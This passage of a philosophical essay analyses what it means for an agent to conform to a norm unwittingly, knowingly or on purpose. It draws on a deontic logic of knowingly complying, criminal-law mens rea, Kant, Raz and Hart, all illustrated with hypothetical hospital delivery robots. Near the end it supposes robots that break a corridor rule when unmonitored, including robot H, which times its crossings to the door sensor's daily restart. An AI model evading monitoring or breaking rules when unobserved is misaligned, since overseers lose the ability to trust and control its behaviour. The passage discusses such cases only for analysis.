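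The same puzzle could arise by accident in a hospital. Suppose robots carrying used instruments have to take the "dirty" lift, and someone has removed the labels from two identical lifts. A robot knows that it ought to take the dirty lift and is able to take it, but cannot do so knowingly. If it guesses right, it conforms on purpose but without knowing that it conforms. If it guesses wrong, it violates the objective obligation, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen would excuse it. Their example is a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but does not know how.

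These logics derive obligations from the value of outcomes, so the modeller must represent the rule about lifts by assigning a lower value to histories in which a robot takes the wrong lift. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) likewise defines what an agent ought to do under uncertainty as the action with the best expected outcome given some condition. Such a model does not represent the norm as something the agent could know about separately from the outcomes.

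### Knowing which plan conforms

The robot at the lifts knows that it may take at least one of them, but it does not know how to comply, because there is no particular lift that it knows it may take. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, notes that adding a knowledge operator to alternating-time temporal logic (the logic of strategies used for the trains in the tunnel) can express only the weaker claim that the agent knows a working strategy exists. In *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), Wang instead treats knowing how as a single notion. An agent knows how to reach a goal from a given starting condition if at least one plan is guaranteed to reach it.

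This means that an agent can fail to know how to do something only because no suitable plan exists. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) adds another reason: a suitable plan exists, but the agent can't distinguish it from an unsuitable one. Its example is someone baking a cake who can beat, fold, whip and so on, and recognises these as different actions, but does not realise that they can give different results. The baker may also think that the order of adding milk and flour makes no difference. Sometimes the cake turns out well, but the baker does not know how to bake it. Agents may also be unaware of some plans.

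*A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying* applies this idea to norms. Its models have four parts, which Areces and colleagues illustrate with the example of a fire in a building.

The starting point is a *transition system*, a diagram of states connected by arrows labelled with actions. It shows what anyone in the building can do. The example has three states:

- **Fire**: there is a fire, and the person can still follow the evacuation procedure.
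- **Stuck**: there is a fire, and the person is trapped in a lift.
- **Safe**: the person has reached a safe place.

The stairs and the ramp lead from *fire* to *safe*. The lift can lead to either *safe* or *stuck*. A person can call the fire brigade only from *safe*, and can keep calm anywhere.

A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. The relevant plans are "pull the alarm, take the stairs, call the fire brigade" (the stairs plan), its counterparts with the ramp and the lift, and "keep calm". A plan is *strongly executable* in a state if it can never break off partway when started there. The lift plan is not strongly executable in *fire*, because the lift may get stuck, which would prevent the person from calling the fire brigade.

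The *normative plans* form a set N. In the example, N contains the stairs plan, the ramp plan and "keep calm", but not the lift plan. Every model must have at least one normative plan that is strongly executable in every state, so that an agent can always comply with some norm. In the example, "keep calm" is such a plan.

Finally, each agent *i* has a collection U(i) of *classes of indistinguishable plans*. Plans in the same class are equally good from the agent's point of view, and no plan belongs to two classes. Agent *i* has taken a safety course, and agent *j* has not:

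- U(i) = { {stairs plan, ramp plan}, {lift plan} }
- U(j) = { {stairs plan, ramp plan, lift plan} }

The logic has two main operators. N(ψ,φ) means that there is a normative way to bring about φ given ψ. It is true if N contains a plan that

1. is strongly executable in every state where ψ holds, and
2. leads from those states only to states where φ holds.

Kcᵢ(ψ,φ) means that agent *i* knowingly complies with φ given ψ. It is true if U(i) contains a class Π such that

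1. every plan in Π belongs to N (Π ⊆ N),
2. every plan in Π is strongly executable in every state where ψ holds, and
3. every plan in Π leads from those states only to states where φ holds.

The conditions cover every plan in the class because the agent might choose any of them.

Let ψ be "there is a fire and the person can follow the procedure", which is true only in *fire*, and let φ be "the person is safe", which is true only in *safe*. N(ψ,φ) is true because of the stairs plan. For the trained agent *i*, the class {stairs plan, ramp plan} satisfies all three conditions, because both plans are in N, neither can break off, and both end in *safe*. So Kcᵢ(ψ,φ) is true. The untrained agent *j* has only one class, and it contains the lift plan, which is not in N. So Kcⱼ(ψ,φ) is false.

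Agent *j* also fails because the lift plan is not strongly executable, so *j* would not know how to get out safely even without any norms. To isolate the effect of the norm, suppose that the lift never gets stuck but the rules still forbid using it. Then *j* knows how to reach safety, because all three plans work, but does not knowingly comply.

Areces and colleagues also put the empty class into every U(i), to represent a plan that always fails. The intended reading, which their proofs assume, is that the empty class is not executable in any state. Read literally, the definition lets the empty class satisfy all three conditions for any ψ and φ, because it contains no plan that could break them. Every agent, including *j*, would then knowingly comply with everything.

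### Axioms and computational cost

Areces and colleagues give a system of axioms that is sound and strongly complete: everything it proves is true in all models of this kind, and whatever follows from a set of formulas in all such models has a proof from them. Among the axioms are:

- Kcᵢ(ψ,φ) → N(ψ,φ). An agent can knowingly comply only if there is a normative way to reach the goal.
- N(φ,⊤). In any situation there is some legal plan (⊤ is a statement that is always true).
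- Both operators remain true if one makes the starting condition more specific or the goal less specific.
- Both operators are global. If a formula such as Kcᵢ(ψ,φ) is true in one state of a model, it is true in every state.

There is no axiom for combining plans, so an agent may knowingly comply in getting from A to B, and in getting from B to C, without knowingly complying in getting from A to C. The omission is sensible because two legal plans can make an illegal sequence. A hospital might allow a robot to deliver used instruments and to collect sterile ones, but not to do one after the other without a wash in between.

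The logic also has relatively low computational complexity. Checking whether a formula is true in a given model takes polynomial time, so the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model is NP-complete, the same as for ordinary propositional logic. The proof shows that a formula with a model always has a small one, which an algorithm can guess and then check. Many stit logics have higher complexity, and some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it has a model. Areces and colleagues chose a narrow language to avoid these problems.

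An extended logic adds an operator for what agents can do by any plan, legal or not. In that logic, knowingly complying implies that a legal way exists, which implies that some way exists. Someone stuck in the lift has no way of reaching safety, so no agent can guarantee safety from every state. The extended logic also has a complete set of axioms, but its exact complexity is an open question.

### Testing the definition

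Kcᵢ(ψ,φ) requires that the agent have a suitable class of plans available, but not that it carry out any of them. The formula is still true if the trained agent takes the lift in a fire. Robot K has both routes available and can tell them apart, so it "knowingly complies" with the corridor rule even while it is driving through the ward on a morning without an errand.

Areces and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they read the formula for the trained agent as knowing how to conform to the evacuation plan. Broersen distinguishes knowing how, which concerns an agent's ability, from knowingly doing, which concerns what the agent is actually doing. By that standard, Kc is a logic of knowing how to comply. It would be easy to close the gap by having the model record the plan the agent carries out and requiring the class containing that plan to satisfy the three conditions.

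A more serious problem is that the class has to lie inside N, but the agent does not have to know what is in N. Suppose an agent *h* has never seen the evacuation procedure but dislikes lifts, and so ranks the stairs and the ramp equally, above the lift. Then *h* has the same classes as the trained agent *i*, so every formula true of *i* is also true of *h*, and *h* counts as knowingly complying.

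By this definition, robot U also knowingly complies with the rule, even though it has no record of the rule and its map is faulty. At ten o'clock, the normative plans are to take the long way or to wait. Because U is unaware of the corridor, the long way is the only plan in its class. That class lies inside N, the plan can't break off, and it reaches the far side of the ward.

Changing the norms gives an equally strange result. Suppose the building's management now permits people to use the reliable lift in a fire. N then includes the lift plan, and the untrained agent *j* begins to comply knowingly without having learned anything.

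Areces and colleagues could reply that *h* has the wrong classes. When they introduce the example, they describe this part of the model as capturing each agent's own judgement about complying with a norm. If the classes should group plans by whether the agent judges them *legal*, a dislike of lifts is irrelevant. As far as *h* knows, all the exits are equally legal, so they belong in one class, and *h* fails just as *j* does.

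This reply deals with *h*, but it relies on the modeller to draw the classes correctly, which the formal definition does not require. The reply also does not deal with U, which has only one plan for crossing to the far side and so no other plan to confuse it with. Even correctly drawn classes show only that an agent separates some plans from others, not which of them it considers legal. Suppose another employee, *m*, has misread the notice and believes that people must use the lift, not the stairs or the ramp. Sorting the plans by *m*'s own judgement gives {stairs plan, ramp plan} and {lift plan}, the same classes as for the trained agent. Under the logic, *m* therefore counts as knowingly complying, even though *m* would head for the lift.

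They could also appeal to their suggestion for future work that different relationships between U(i) and N could represent different levels of responsibility. But *i* and *m* have the same classes, so no condition that relates only U(i) to N could separate them. This includes the condition that each of an agent's classes lie either entirely inside N or entirely outside it, so that the agent never confuses a legal plan with an illegal one.

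The model does not include each agent's view of the norms. Areces and colleagues could add a set Nᵢ, the plans that agent *i* believes to be normative, and require the class to lie inside both N and Nᵢ. The trained agent would still qualify. Agent *m* would not, because *m* believes the stairs are forbidden, and neither would *h* or U, since they have no beliefs about what the norms permit. Adding Nᵢ would depart from the original approach. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*, on which this logic builds, has no notion of "knowing that", and its operator cannot express whether an agent knows which plans it can tell apart.

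In Broersen's language, the formula Kₐ(O[a]φ ∧ [a]φ) concerns what the agent is doing and requires the agent to know about the obligation, so it models knowing conformity better than Kc does, though in a more complex logic. But robot K satisfies the formula just as P does. On a morning with an errand, K knows that it ought to stay out of the corridor and that it is doing so, but it is staying out because it is collecting a temperature log elsewhere.

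## Aiming to conform: how a purpose differs from a known result

Robots K and P both know that the long way satisfies the corridor rule, but only P takes it in order to keep the rule. K merely foresees that it will keep the rule while collecting its temperature log. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have long distinguished what an agent aims at from what it only foresees, mostly in cases where the result is harmful, such as a death. The distinction applies equally when the result is that an agent keeps a rule.

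### Aims and foreseen results

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman and is reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Two bombers want to weaken an enemy country. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and so terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that his bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, but after much worry he has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both men expect the children to die, but on the commonsense view only Terror Bomber intends their deaths, as a means to victory.

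The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, makes a similar distinction. A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a child rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The advocate is practically certain that the night guard will die, but would prefer not to hurt him. If the guard dies, the advocate has killed him knowingly but not purposely.

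The Code applies the same two words to the nature of a person's conduct. P conforms purposely because its object is to take a route that the rule allows. K conforms knowingly because it is aware that its route is of that kind. The comparison needs only the idea of an object, so it does not depend on whether a robot can be "conscious". Strategic Bomber and the advocate regret what they foresee and K does not, but regret does not distinguish a foreseen result from an aim. K would still conform only knowingly if its program recorded every conforming trip as a success but the record never influenced its choice of route.

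Under the Code, proof of purpose is enough wherever a law requires knowledge. But the examples of K and the robot that guesses the right lift show that, for conformity, neither purpose nor knowledge can substitute for the other.

A purpose can also be conditional. When P's clock fails, P wants to stay out of the corridor *if* the rule is in force. The Code generally counts a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. Conditional aims may be normal among people. In Cristina Bicchieri's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, people prefer to conform to a social norm on condition that they expect others to conform and to approve of conforming. A robot that kept the corridor rule only while the rest of the fleet did would still conform on purpose on mornings when it went round for that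 reason.

### What an aim does in a plan

Bratman explains intention by the three roles it plays in planning. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* formalises these roles for artificial agents, along with the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Each role would show up as a difference between P and K.

Someone who intends a result has to find a means to it. A person who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to get to the airport. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, which Strategic Bomber doesn't need to know. If P's clock fails, P has a reason to ask another robot for the time. If a cleaning machine blocks the long way, P looks for another permitted route or waits. In the same situation, K looks for another place within radio range of the medicine fridge, and goes to the ward corridor if it is in range.

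A purpose rules out plans that conflict with it. Terror Bomber cannot order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, because that would defeat his plan. Strategic Bomber can, and might be relieved by the evacuation. Suppose a nurse asks for a robot to collect linen from the ward corridor at 10:15. P declines or offers to come at eleven. K accepts if the detour leaves time for the temperature log.

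The encyclopedia reports a human example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. Starving Ik hunter-gatherers hunted alone so that they would not be forced to share their prey. Someone who cared nothing for the norm of sharing could have hunted with others and kept the meat, but these hunters planned around the norm. They may only have wanted to avoid disapproval, but in that case they kept the norm deliberately, as a means to that end, and not as a side effect.

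An agent that aims to conform tries again when something stops it from conforming. If a porter pushes P into the closed corridor, P backs out, while K carries on if that is now the quickest way to finish its errand. P cannot undo the breach of a prohibition, so trying again means ending the breach quickly and staying out afterwards. The difference is clearer with an obligation, such as a rule that robots must return used trays by noon. If the lift breaks down, P tries another lift or asks a porter for help. A robot that was going to pass the tray store only because it was on the way to its charger goes to a different charger and does not return the trays.

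Robot S, which keeps the rule to avoid the penalty, behaves like P in all of these cases as long as the penalty makes keeping the rule worthwhile. This is the right result, because agents intend their means as well as their ends. Terror Bomber, for example, intends to kill children only as a means. S differs from P in when it would give up, since it would no longer need to keep the rule if it could switch off the door sensor.

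But an ordinary route planner that heavily penalizes routes through the corridor would also look for other routes, refuse the linen and back out after a push, even with no record of any rule. Bratman's marks therefore show that an agent is aiming at something, but not that it is aiming to conform.

### Wanting the corridor empty

Suppose the hospital buys a fifth robot, E, whose aim is to keep the ward corridor empty from 9 to 11 so that the doctors can do their rounds in peace. E has the hospital's rule in its memory and knows that taking the long way satisfies it. Unlike K, which stays out of the corridor as a side effect of something else, E stays out deliberately. It looks for ways to keep the corridor empty, rules out plans that conflict with this aim and tries again when an attempt fails, but it would do all of this even if there were no rule.

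The difference from P appears when the hospital amends the rule and tells both robots.

| Amendment | Robot P | Robot E |
|---|---|---|
| The closed hours move to 2–4 p.m. | uses the corridor in the morning, avoids it in the afternoon | avoids it in the morning, uses it in the afternoon |
| The ban now covers a second corridor | avoids both | avoids only the first |
| Workmen need the long way, so robots must use the corridor at all hours | uses the corridor | stays out from 9 to 11 |

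E can also break the rule as it stands. If another robot breaks down in the corridor at 10, E might drive in to push it out, since one short intrusion leaves the corridor empty for the rest of the morning. P would wait outside and call for help. The rule governs what each robot does, whereas E aims for an empty corridor, no matter which robot empties it. An engineer could fix this by giving E the narrower aim of keeping itself out from 9 to 11, but E would still ignore any amendment to the rule.

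Criminal law makes the same distinction for breaking rules. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person can commit an offence purposely without knowing that it is an offence, unless the law in question requires that knowledge. The person's purpose concerns the conduct, not breaking the law. Similarly, E purposely does what the rule prescribes without having the purpose of keeping the rule. Philosophers would say that E aims at the prescribed act *de re* (at that very act), while P aims at it *de dicto* (at whatever fits the description "what the rule requires").

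In a program, the difference depends on where the planner gets its instructions. P's planner has to look up the hospital's current rule. If an engineer copies "corridor, 9 to 11" into the planner as a fixed instruction, the robot becomes a version of E, and nobody will notice until the rule is first amended. P could aim to conform to the corridor rule and ignore the hospital's other rules. But the program has to identify the corridor rule by something other than its content, such as its number in the rulebook or the office that issues it, so that it still picks out the same rule after the content changes.

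A robot might also share the hospital's reason for the rule and go round because the patients need quiet. It would adapt to many amendments, since hospitals often change a rule when the reason for it changes. But it would act differently from P when the hospital changed the rule for another reason. If the hospital opened the corridor at ten to shorten deliveries of blood, P would start using it, while a robot that aimed only to preserve quiet would keep going round.

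### Conforming by malfunction

An agent can aim to conform, and conform, without conforming *because* of its aim. Suppose P has decided to take the long route, but before it moves, a porter who needs the space pushes it down that route. P conforms, but its aim did not cause it to.

An aim can also cause the conforming behaviour by accident, and then it is harder to say what has gone wrong. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he did not let go intentionally.

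A robot can have the same kind of accident. P reaches the junction at ten o'clock, looks up the rule and sends its steering unit the instruction to turn left, down the long way. A programming error attaches the full text of the rule to the message, which makes it too long and crashes the steering unit. When the unit restarts, the wheels turn left, as they do after every restart, and P rolls down the long way. P aimed to conform and did conform, and without that aim it would not have sent the message that crashed the unit.

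The *Model Penal Code* says that a reflex, a convulsion, or any other bodily movement that is not "a product of the effort or determination of the actor" is not a voluntary act. The swing of P's wheels seems to fit this description. But P's determination set off the swing, and in that sense the swing is a product of it, so "product" raises the same difficulty as "because".

P's aim triggered the movement but did not guide it. Normally, an instruction to turn left sends P left and an instruction to turn right sends it right, but after the crash P would have gone left whatever the message contained. Richard Holton, whom Galoob and Hill cite, makes the related claim that conforming to a moral norm intentionally requires being "counterfactually guided" by it.

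Philosophers have not agreed on a general account of how an aim must cause an action. An engineer can often manage without one, because a conventional robot's design specifies how an instruction should reach the wheels, and the crash departs from that design. This approach helps less with a controller that learned to steer from examples, because nobody specified the intermediate steps.

Accidents in an agent's beliefs are different, because they can prevent it from knowing that it conforms without preventing it from conforming on purpose. Suppose P's memory wrongly lists the closed hours as 10 to 12, and its clock is an hour fast. At half past nine the clock shows half past ten, so P concludes that the corridor is closed and goes round. The two errors cancel, and P keeps the rule every day. If a technician corrects only the clock, P will drive through the ward at half past nine the next morning.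 P does not know that it is conforming, because it is wrong about what the rule says. But its aim controls its steering in the ordinary way, so it conforms on purpose, like a robot that guesses the right lift.

An agent with the right aim and full control can also fail to conform. If P has last week's rulebook, it may drive into a corridor that the hospital has just closed. In Raz's paper *Reasons*, acting with a purpose is acting for a reason *as things appear to the agent*, so P still has its purpose despite the mistake. Conforming on purpose also requires that the agent actually conform. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, makes a parallel distinction between being guided by a reason, which is possible even when the action fails, and acting for a reason, which implies success.

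An agent therefore conforms to a norm on purpose if

1. its behaviour satisfies the norm;
2. it aims, as an end or as a means, to satisfy that norm, whatever the norm currently requires; and
3. this aim controls the behaviour, so that what the agent does depends on what it takes the norm to require.

P fails the first condition when it has last week's rulebook. K and E fail the second, and P fails the third on the morning its steering unit crashes.

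### Kant, Raz and Brennan

Older philosophical distinctions divide agents differently. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Immanuel Kant separated acting *in conformity with* duty from acting *from* duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant denied that his action had moral worth, since he did not do it from duty.

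Raz draws a similar distinction for reasons in general, between *complying* with a reason, which means acting for it, and merely *conforming* to it. Hass gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because a passenger asks. The driver complies with the passenger's wish but merely conforms to the law.

Brennan and his colleagues say that someone *follows* a norm by treating it as a reason in its own right, and *conforms* by treating it as a purely instrumental reason, such as a way to avoid disapproval. The table applies all three distinctions to the original robots, leaving aside whether a robot can have duties.

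| | U | K | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | in conformity with duty | in conformity with duty | in conformity with duty | from duty |
| Raz | conforms | conforms | conforms | complies |
| Brennan and colleagues | neither | neither | conforms | follows |
| Kind of conformity | unwitting | knowing only | purposive, as a means | purposive, for its own sake |

Kant and Raz ask whether the agent acts for the right reason. S does not, so they put S in the same class as U, although S plans around the rule and U has never heard of it. Brennan and his colleagues separate S from K, but neither of their two categories fits K, whose errand has nothing to do with the norm. None of the three distinctions was designed to mark the boundary between K and S, where conforming on purpose begins.

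Brennan's "conforming" also covers two kinds of agent that the second condition separates. Galoob and Hill's example of conforming is Ann, who keeps her promises because her deity requires it. If the deity commands "keep your promises", Ann aims at the acts her community's norm requires but need not care about the norm, much like robot E. If the deity commands "obey the norms of your community", she aims to conform to the norm as a means of pleasing her deity.

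Acting for a norm's sake is not always admirable. By the standard that Hass attributes to Raz, someone complies with the law against homicide only if they refrain from killing because it is against the law, not because murder is immoral. Brennan and his colleagues likewise hold that people who refrain from rape because it degrades and harms the victim are conforming to the moral norm, not following it. They think people usually keep moral norms in this way. Most people would prefer a neighbour who refrained out of concern for the victim to one who refrained only because of a rule. "Purposive" therefore describes an agent's relation to a norm and does not imply praise.

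They then argue that following a legal or moral norm is rare and even irrational, because it takes a non-instrumental desire to act in accordance with the norm, which people generally lack. They exempt only some social norms. Galoob and Hill reply that this view of motivation is controversial and that the book does not defend it. They prefer Bratman's idea that internalising a norm means treating it as giving reasons in one's reasoning and planning. Bratman's version is also easier to build, because P needs only a planner that treats the current rule as a consideration in its own right, rather than a non-instrumental desire to conform.

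Hass's deeper objection is that nobody can comply in Raz's sense, because people cannot isolate one reason from all the others. Hass cites brain-imaging research that found no specifically moral part of the brain, and argues that every mode of reasoning is entangled with others. The objection has little force against P, whose planner can store the rule as a separate entry that an engineer can find and delete. It may have more force against an agent built on a large language model, which need not store its considerations separately.

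### When conforming is enough

If a robot does what a rule requires, it is not obvious why its aims should matter. Raz thought that reasons normally require only conformity. Heuer, who develops his view, explains that what satisfies a reason depends on its content. A visit satisfies a reason to visit a friend, whatever prompts it. Being guided by the reason is useful if it makes the visit more likely, but sometimes such guidance makes conformity less likely. Heuer mentions Mark Schroeder's example of a surprise party, which is a reason for its guest of honour to turn up. A guest who came for that reason would already know about the party, so it would not be a surprise.

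Raz, in *Reason, Reasons & Normativity*, adds that automatic processes that bypass reasoning are often the best way to conform to reasons. Hunger gets animals to eat without any thought about nutrition. A keep-out zone on a robot's map works similarly.

On this view, the hospital has no complaint against K on a morning when K has an errand. It still has a derivative reason to prefer P, because P's aim makes conformity more likely when the errands, the penalty or the map may change.

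Obligations might seem to demand more. Raz held that an obligation combines an ordinary reason to act with an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should not stay away because they are a bit tired or because a neighbour is giving a nice brunch. Heuer argues that this restricts a person's motives only for *breaking* the promise. If they turn up purely because lunch will be fun, they have done nothing wrong. (Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation at all.)

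Slavkovik and colleagues' classifier has the same asymmetry, since it examines an agent's reasons only after a breach. Heuer's argument supports that design, at least for deciding whether an agent has met its obligations. The argument does not help a designer predict whether the agent will meet them in the future.

Hass reads Raz as requiring compliance for mandatory norms. Hass argues that if such norms required only conformity, they would merely state what people already had reason to do. Hass also argues that an exclusionary reason may exclude so much that the norm itself is the only reason left to act on. Heuer's asymmetry answers the second argument, because reasons that support keeping the norm remain available. The first argument also seems weak, because a promise to meet for lunch creates a new reason to go, and going satisfies that reason whatever the motive.

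The strongest evidence against Raz's view comes from norms that govern how an agent deliberates. In one of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests. A parent who picks the school that is best for the child, but only because it is nearby, has broken that promise.

Galoob and Hill describe a bored dentist who has to extract a particular tooth. He decides to count the syllables in the next sentence his assistant says and pull the tooth with that number. She says "How's it going, boss?", which has five syllables, and tooth number five happens to be the right one. Galoob and Hill argue that he violates the norms of dentistry, because the patient's interests played no part in his decision. A defender of behavioural norms could answer that he breached a norm against taking reckless risks with patients, but whether he took such a risk depends on how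 he deliberated about which tooth to pull.

Legal scholars make the same claim about fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who must act in someone else's interests. *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (Galoob and Leib, 2014) argues that a person can satisfy a promise by accident but cannot be loyal by accident. Fordham Law's *In Fiduciaries We Trust* contrasts fiduciary norms with criminal ones, for which deliberation matters only once the behaviour has violated the norm. The claim is disputed. Criddle and Fox-Decent, whose fiduciary theory of administrative law it threatens, call these deliberative characteristics of fiduciary norms "alleged".

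Even if the claim is right, it does not imply that these norms require purposive conformity. A dentist who pulls the correct tooth because it is decayed has deliberated properly, even if he never thought about the norms of dentistry. The case shows that some norms apply to reasoning as well as to movement, so "behaviour that satisfies the norm" has to include the reasoning.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent must choose suppliers on price and quality, ignoring whether the agent's manufacturer owns them. An agent that picks the best supplier *because* the manufacturer owns it violates the norm, but its purchases alone will not show this. An agent whose database doesn't record ownership satisfies the norm without knowing that it exists. An agent can therefore conform unwittingly to a norm about deliberation, just as robot U does to a norm about corridors.

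A few norms may require people to aim at conforming, not just to conform. Galoob and Hill suggest that in many communities, someone who is faithful to their spouse only because a detected affair would bring disapproval would be said to fail to follow the norm of fidelity. Part of the complaint is about reliability, since such a spouse might stray if there were no risk of being caught. But the complaint would probably survive even if detection were certain and the spouse never strayed, because the other partner wants to matter for their own sake. It is harder to see what complaint would remain against robot S if the door sensor never failed and the penalty never changed.

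## Sanctions, habits and rules followed without thought

Robot S stays out of the ward corridor on purpose, but only to avoid ten minutes in its bay. Several theories of norms nevertheless do not count agents like S as full rule-followers.

### Keeping a rule to avoid the penalty

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a norm prescribes a motive as well as an action. Ideally, people obey because they recognise the authority behind the norm. Obeying to escape a sanction is only "sub-ideal", and accidental conformity does not satisfy the norm. His analogy is a pregnant woman who claims a seat on a bus as her right. If a passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, or out of pity, or for two dollars, she gets the seat but he has not acknowledged her right. She owes him gratitude if he acted out of pity, but nothing if he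 respected her right.

That seems correct about rights, but it is hard to apply to the corridor. The hospital wants the ward quiet, and a robot's acknowledgement of the hospital's authority would not make the ward any quieter. Castelfranchi also does not exclude S entirely, since he counts avoiding sanctions as a kind of obedience. At the core of both this kind and the ideal kind, the subject obeys without having to understand the norm's purpose or agree with it.

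Someone who wants to exclude S might appeal to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1961 that theories of law built on sanctions leave out the "internal point of view". In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro explains this as the attitude of accepting a rule as a standard of conduct. People who accept a rule conform to it, criticise those who break it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and express it with words like "ought" and "wrong". The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of its penalties, lacks this attitude. S lacks it too, since it has no objection when another robot drives through the ward.

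But as Shapiro points out, Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, unreflecting tradition or a wish to do as others do. Judges might apply the law only to earn their salaries. The bad man lacks a standing commitment to the rule, though such a commitment can arise from self-interest.

Suppose a fifth delivery robot, J, adopts the hospital's whole rulebook because its manufacturer earns a fee for every robot that does so. After that, J's planner no longer considers penalties, and J reports other robots that break the rules. J accepts the corridor rule in Hart's sense, although the reason is money. If the door sensor fails, J stays out, as P does. J might abandon the rulebook if the fee ended.

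Hart's signs of acceptance are not quite enough to show that a group accepts a rule. In *The Internal Aspect of Social Rules*, Perry reports an objection by the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock. Cricketers move closer to the batsman when a slow bowler is bowling, criticise teammates who don't, and say that they "ought" to have done so. They do this because they think it is good play, although cricket has no rule requiring it.

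Perry's solution is to understand acceptance as treating something as true in a particular context for practical reasons, whether or not one believes it. For example, during shop hours sales assistants treat it as true that the customer is always right, and after closing they complain to each other about the customers. In Warnock's example of a real rule, an umpire ends the over after six balls even when a seventh would be excellent. J can accept the corridor rule in this way while on shift, without having a view on whether closing the corridor is a good idea. An engineer could build this attitude by giving the planner the premise "robots ought to stay out".

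In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) require more than Hart does, since they characterise norms partly by *intrinsic motivation*, the desire to comply as an ultimate end. Their examples include tipping at a highway restaurant one will never visit again and not littering on a lonely beach. They also cite experiments in which anonymous strangers cooperate in games played only once. Gächter and colleagues call the importance of intrinsic motivation "particularly controversial".

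Sripada and Stich do not claim that the motive works alone. People can want to comply for its own sake and also fear the penalty, and instrumental reasons can still lead them to break the norm. A small calculation shows how the two motives combine. Suppose a robot counts breaking the current rule as a cost of *w* minutes in itself, on top of the penalty. If the sensor catches a fraction *p* of crossings, the corridor costs 4 + *w* + 10*p* minutes against 6 for the long way, so the robot keeps the rule when

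*w* + 10*p* > 2

| Cost of a breach in itself | Sensor catches every crossing | Sensor catches one in ten | Sensor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (robot S) | keeps the rule | breaks it | breaks it |
| 1.5 minutes | keeps the rule | keeps it | breaks it |
| 3 minutes | keeps the rule | keeps it | keeps it |

The robot in the middle row has some intrinsic motivation, but it still needs a little monitoring. Even the robot in the bottom row would drive through the ward with the sensor off if a broken lift made the long way take eight minutes, because crossing would then save four minutes.

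The two views of S therefore lead to different predictions when monitoring stops. If S counts as conforming on purpose, knowing that an agent conforms on purpose is not enough to predict whether it will continue, because that also depends on what the purpose is. If only intrinsically motivated agents count as following the norm, followers should continue unless the temptation grows, and a drop in conformity shows how much of the earlier conformity depended on other motives. On Hart's view, the agents that continue are those with a standing commitment, including J.

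All three predictions concern what the agents *believe* about monitoring. If the sensor fails without warning, S keeps taking the long way until it finds out, so a month of good behaviour after the failure might only mean that the robots don't know about it.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), the sociologist Weber held that rules people keep purely out of expediency are generally much less stable than rules they keep from habit, which are in turn less stable than rules they consider binding. This ranking agrees with the general suspicion of S. But Weber also observed that self-interest can produce very stable regularities without any norm, as it does among dealers in a market. If beds filled the ward corridor every morning and crossing took seven minutes, S would stay out even with the sensor off because it would save time, and it would no longer be aiming to keep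 the rule.

It makes sense to count S as conforming on purpose, as long as we specify that it conforms "as a means". Excluding S would group it with K, even though K does not plan around the rule. The point of excluding S would be to guarantee reliable conformity, but intrinsic motivation does not guarantee that either.

### Letting a rule guide a violation

A rule can also guide an agent that breaks it. In *Nomotropismo*, Conte (2000) calls acting with reference to rules "nomotropism", a word formed like "heliotropism", the turning of plants towards the sun. In Weber's earlier, standard example, a thief works in secret because the law against theft is in force, so he orients his action to the law while breaking it. Weber's duellist orients himself to two conflicting sets of rules. He fights because the code of honour demands it, and he hides the duel or gives himself up to the police because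 the criminal law forbids duelling.

Passerini Glazel (2015), in *Shared Norms and Nomotrophic Behaviour*, adds the example of a card cheat who pulls an ace from his sleeve. The cheat breaks the rules of poker, but the ace is valuable to him only because of those rules.

Chiodelli and Moroni (2013), in *The complex nexus between informality and the law*, use the idea to explain housing that poor families build without permission. They distinguish violations by people who don't know the law from violations that the law helps to shape. A law can affect people's behaviour even when they don't conform to it. Many of these families know that the authorities could evict them, so they build in ways that lower this risk and improve their chances of official recognition.

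A hypothetical robot, H, has discovered that the door sensor restarts at ten o'clock every morning, so it waits by the door and crosses during the restart. If the hospital lifts the rule, H stops waiting and crosses whenever it likes. If the hospital moves the closed hours, H changes its plans too. H's behaviour therefore depends on the rule as closely as P's does. A change in an agent's behaviour when a norm changes is not yet evidence that the agent aims to conform, because that depends on the direction of the change.

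S is harder to classify on a day without a penalty. It looks up the rule, finds no penalty for breaking it, and drives through the ward exactly as it would if there were no rule. S does not violate the rule in ignorance, but the rule has no effect on what S does, whereas it did affect when H crossed. An agent that considers a rule and then ignores it does not fit easily into either of Chiodelli and Moroni's two kinds of violation.

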